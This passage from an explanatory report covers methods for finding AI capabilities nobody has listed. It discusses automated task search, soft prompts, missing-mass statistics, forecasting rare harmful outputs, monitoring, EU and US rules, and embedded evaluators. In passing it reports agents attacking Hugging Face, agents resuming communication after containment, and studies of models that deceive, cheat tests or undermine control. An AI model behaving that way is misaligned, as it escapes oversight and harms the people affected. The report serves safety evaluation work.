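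The search also depends on which tasks the scientist model can come up with. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject model, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had. One was to design a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models, but models trained on similar text may miss the same capabilities.

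Most of the published successes are new tasks rather than new abilities. People already knew, for example, that GPT-4o could solve logic puzzles. All the tasks were single exchanges of text, so they could not have revealed an ability that takes hundreds of steps, or one that appears only when agents work together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How little input does a behaviour need?

A model may have an ability that no prompt written by people or other models brings out. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, looks for such abilities with soft prompts. A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is made of such lists, but they need not correspond to any real words. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does a chosen task as well as possible, while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

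The length of the soft prompt then gives a rough measure of how far the model is from the behaviour. Nordby calls this the conditional distance:

C(*M*, *D*, *T*) = the smallest *n* for which L(*M*, *D*, *n*) ≤ *T*

Here *L* is the error of model *M* on task data *D* with a soft prompt of *n* tokens, and *T* is the highest acceptable error. The behaviour is easy to reach if one token is enough, but if hundreds are needed, the prompt may be supplying much of the ability, as the dictionary does in Greenblatt and colleagues' translation example.

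Nordby tried this on very small models. These are the errors for one with 70 million parameters, where lower is better:

| Task | No soft prompt | 1 token | 4 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a single token | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Find a path across a grid | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Predict ordinary text | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.41 |

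The model could repeat a token almost perfectly with a soft prompt of four tokens. In chess it kept improving until the prompt reached about 512 tokens, but even the best chess model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no real chess ability, only parts that helped them imitate the notation.

The last row is the most relevant to unlisted abilities, because the tester doesn't have to name one. If a soft prompt made a model better at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, the model might not have been predicting as well as it could. Nordby found no such improvement. The result would be harder to interpret for a chatbot, because developers train it further to change how it continues a text.

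Training a soft prompt to find a more specific ability requires examples of the target task, so the method can't search for an ability nobody has described. It also requires access to the model's parameters. Nordby's training was sometimes unstable and often stopped before it had finished, and the experiments don't show how well soft prompts would work on the largest models.

### Looking inside the model

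Researchers can also study a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Park and colleagues' experiments with coloured circles showed that intervening on this activity can bring out an ability before ordinary prompts do. In principle, researchers could find signs of abilities nobody had thought to test for. For example, if part of a network became active whenever a text contained clues to its author's identity, they would have a reason to test whether the model could name authors.

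Inspecting a model's internals is more useful for suggesting new tests than for ruling abilities out. Someone still has to recognise what a given part of the network represents, and finding that a model represents a concept doesn't show that it can use the concept well.

### Estimating what the search has missed

Testers can use the pattern of their discoveries to estimate what they have not yet found. Suppose they log 400 findings about a model and sort them into types. Twenty types appear once, ten appear twice and the rest appear more often.

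Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is the share of findings whose type has appeared only once:

*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* = 20/400 = 5%

To see why this works, we can remove each finding from the log in turn and check whether the other 399 include its type. In 20 of the 400 cases they don't, so the removed finding would have been of a new type.

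A second formula, Chao1, which takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many types remain unseen:

*f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>) = 20<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 10) = 20

Here *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of types that appeared twice. The formula is about right if all types are equally common. If some are rarer than others, more remain unseen than it estimates, so testers should read the result as "at least about 20".

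Together, the two estimates give a rough idea of how many new types further searching would reveal. If 20 unseen types share 5 per cent of future findings equally, each has a 0.25 per cent chance of turning up in any one finding. Another 400 findings would reveal about 13 of them. Geneticists use the same reasoning to decide how many more genomes to sequence, and AI testers could use it to decide when to stop searching.

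*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) explains that the systematic error in the 5 per cent estimate shrinks in proportion as the number of findings grows. The true share also varies by chance. A general bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) allows a 37 per cent chance that, after 400 findings, the true share is at least five points above its expected value, though for most distributions the chance would be much smaller.

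A bigger problem is that both formulas assume the findings are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but testers read one another's reports. After Kelsey Piper's article, many people may have asked Claude to identify them, and logging each success separately would make new types look rarer than they are. If a company paid only for new discoveries, almost every type in its log would appear once, which would make new types look more common than they are.

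The result also depends on how testers sort their findings. If they paired the 20 types that appeared once to make ten broader types, each would appear twice, and both estimates would fall to zero even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. A new harness can also change the distribution, as one did for GPT-4 in Minecraft.

Finally, the estimates leave out any ability that testers would not recognise if they saw it, because they would never log it. The estimates also do not measure how important the missing types are. The 5 per cent might consist of trivial abilities or include a new way to break into computers.

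After 5,000 rounds of the automated search, about 20 per cent of the proposals were still new, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that they had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. This is reasonable, but the figure isn't an estimate of how much remains to be found, because the scientist model had access to earlier tasks and was meant to propose different ones.

### Forecasting a behaviour that has not appeared

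Once testers can name a behaviour, they can estimate more precisely how often it will occur. A query that fails once may succeed if someone repeats it 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this small success rate, called the elicitation probability, for each query in a sample, then study how the highest rate grows as the sample gets larger.

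They found that the growth often follows a regular curve:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>

Only one query in *n* has a probability of producing the behaviour higher than *Q*(*n*). Testers estimate how *Q*(*n*) changes with *n* from the ten highest probabilities in their sample. Suppose *Q* is 10<sup>−4</sup> for 100 queries and 10<sup>−3</sup> for 1,000. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be −2.25 for 10,000 queries and about −1.7 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 2 per cent of the time, even though the testers may never have seen it happen.

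Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true rate 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, it was that close 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a large error, but the forecast can still distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in a million. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

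In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact answer, which is easier than recognising every harmful answer. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers, whereas attackers change their approach when it fails. Above all, developers can't use the method until someone has defined the behaviour. It is useful once an open-ended search has turned up a strange result and the developer needs to know how often users will see it.

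### Decisions that work with an incomplete list

A developer can take precautions before it knows exactly which abilities a model has. One is to leave a safety margin by acting at a score below the one it considers dangerous. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If better harnesses usually add 15 points after release, and the test has a random error of 5 points, the developer should strengthen its safeguards when a model scores 40 per cent.

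A safety margin protects against under-measured abilities, but it can't be applied to an ability that has no test score. It can be more helpful for a developer to show that a new model scores lower on broad benchmarks than an older one it considers safe. If abilities rise together, the new model is probably also weaker at things nobody has listed. Years of public use may also have revealed many of the older model's abilities. The comparison is less reassuring when the new model can do a new kind of task, such as operating a computer.

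Training compute provides an even earlier signal, because a developer can calculate it before running any tests. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations (6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), just below the threshold.

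A compute threshold can miss efficient models. If a better training method achieved the same results with a third of the compute, a model could match one trained with 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and still fall below the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code expressed doubts about the compute threshold in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. High compute is still a useful reason to examine a model more closely, as long as low compute doesn't automatically exempt one. Some companies also assess smaller specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

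Staged release gives people more chances to find what the testers missed. In the earlier example, 50 testers had an 18 per cent chance of noticing the unsuspected ability. If the developer gave 1,000 trusted users access and each held 20 conversations, the chance would rise to about 86 per cent. The developer could still withdraw the model, unless it had published the weights. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that withdrawing a model helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, since a sudden disaster may leave no time to react.

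Monitoring can continue after full release and during internal use. A monitor can look for effects, such as an unexpected internet connection, even if nobody knows which ability produced them. Jones and colleagues suggest developers could track the highest elicitation probabilities in real time and update their forecasts as people change how they use the model.

When monitoring catches an unlisted capability, incident reporting lets other developers add it to their lists. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that three American agencies issued in October 2026. They include watching for unexpected activity, notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. Confirming containment might have stopped OpenAI's agents from communicating again after the July restart.

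A developer can bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such arguments would be easier to challenge if developers declared and defended their assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose. For unlisted abilities, the best safety case may be one that holds even if the model has them. It could argue that the model cannot reach the internet, which someone can check without listing everything the model might do there. Anthropic's breaches occurred partly because nobody had properly checked that assumption.

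### What governments require

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a search for the unexpected. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. One of its measures, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), says that evaluations should include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

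According to the same sentence, the purpose of this testing is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning a risk the developer has already identified. Developers must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. But a company could follow the wording by exploring freely within the risks it has identified, without searching for abilities that fit none of them.

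The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what they should have access to, including the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find suitable ones after reasonable efforts.

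Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. They include reporting serious incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. METR's sample framework (2025) shows how a company might put the code into practice. It combines open-ended testing with safety margins and sets points during development when evaluations must take place.

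American pre-release testing is voluntary and harder to judge. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House completed its framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking ability, a capability already on every major developer's list. CBS News (2026) reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* that the document was still unreleased in September.

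Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that CAISSI, the government's testing centre, has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments, has no permanent leader and receives only $10 million a year. It has continued some work, including helping to write the October incident practices. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes another project, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have both harmless and harmful uses, but this also measures a danger that people have already named.

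### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

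OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to get a high score by cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
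- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Goodfire** will study the internals of models during training.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the access will help to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". That is the right aim for unlisted problems, but the four projects mainly concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. Transluce's review comes closest to examining what is missing from a list of tests.

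The arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve members of the assessors' teams, and will choose which OpenAI employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the work, reaches a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can at least explain publicly what it was unable to assess.

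Restricted access makes it especially hard to search for unexpected capabilities, because an evaluator who has to agree in advance on which files to read and which people to question must already have some idea of what to look for. An employee can follow up things they come across by chance, such as a strange remark at lunch.

### Costs and objections

Precautions against unknown abilities will often prove unnecessary. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, five of which reveal something worrying. A monitor that catches four of those five and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Only about one alert in 250 would be a real problem, and staff might begin to ignore the alerts. More intensive searches have a similar problem. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising a prompt to produce a behaviour can find cases too rare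 ever to come up in practice and still miss the cases that matter.

Searching also takes time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can compare a model with its predecessors within days, while testing for particular dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. An open-ended search has no natural end, so a company has to decide in advance when to stop, or it will stop when commercial pressure forces it to. Embedded evaluators can reduce the delay by working during training, and a limited release can let some users benefit while testing continues.

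The most awkward objection is that looking for abilities can help create or spread them. Lu and colleagues note that a model could also learn from their automatically invented tasks, and so might improve itself. Fine-tuning a model to bring out a dangerous skill leaves the tester with a model that uses it readily, and publishing the method shows others how to do the same. A company can keep the results within a separate testing team, but then outsiders can't check its conclusions.

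How much this objection matters depends on who else can search. If a model's weights are public, other people can look for its abilities whether or not the developer does, so not searching offers little protection. The objection is much stronger for an internal model with a dangerous ability that nobody outside the company could have discovered for years.
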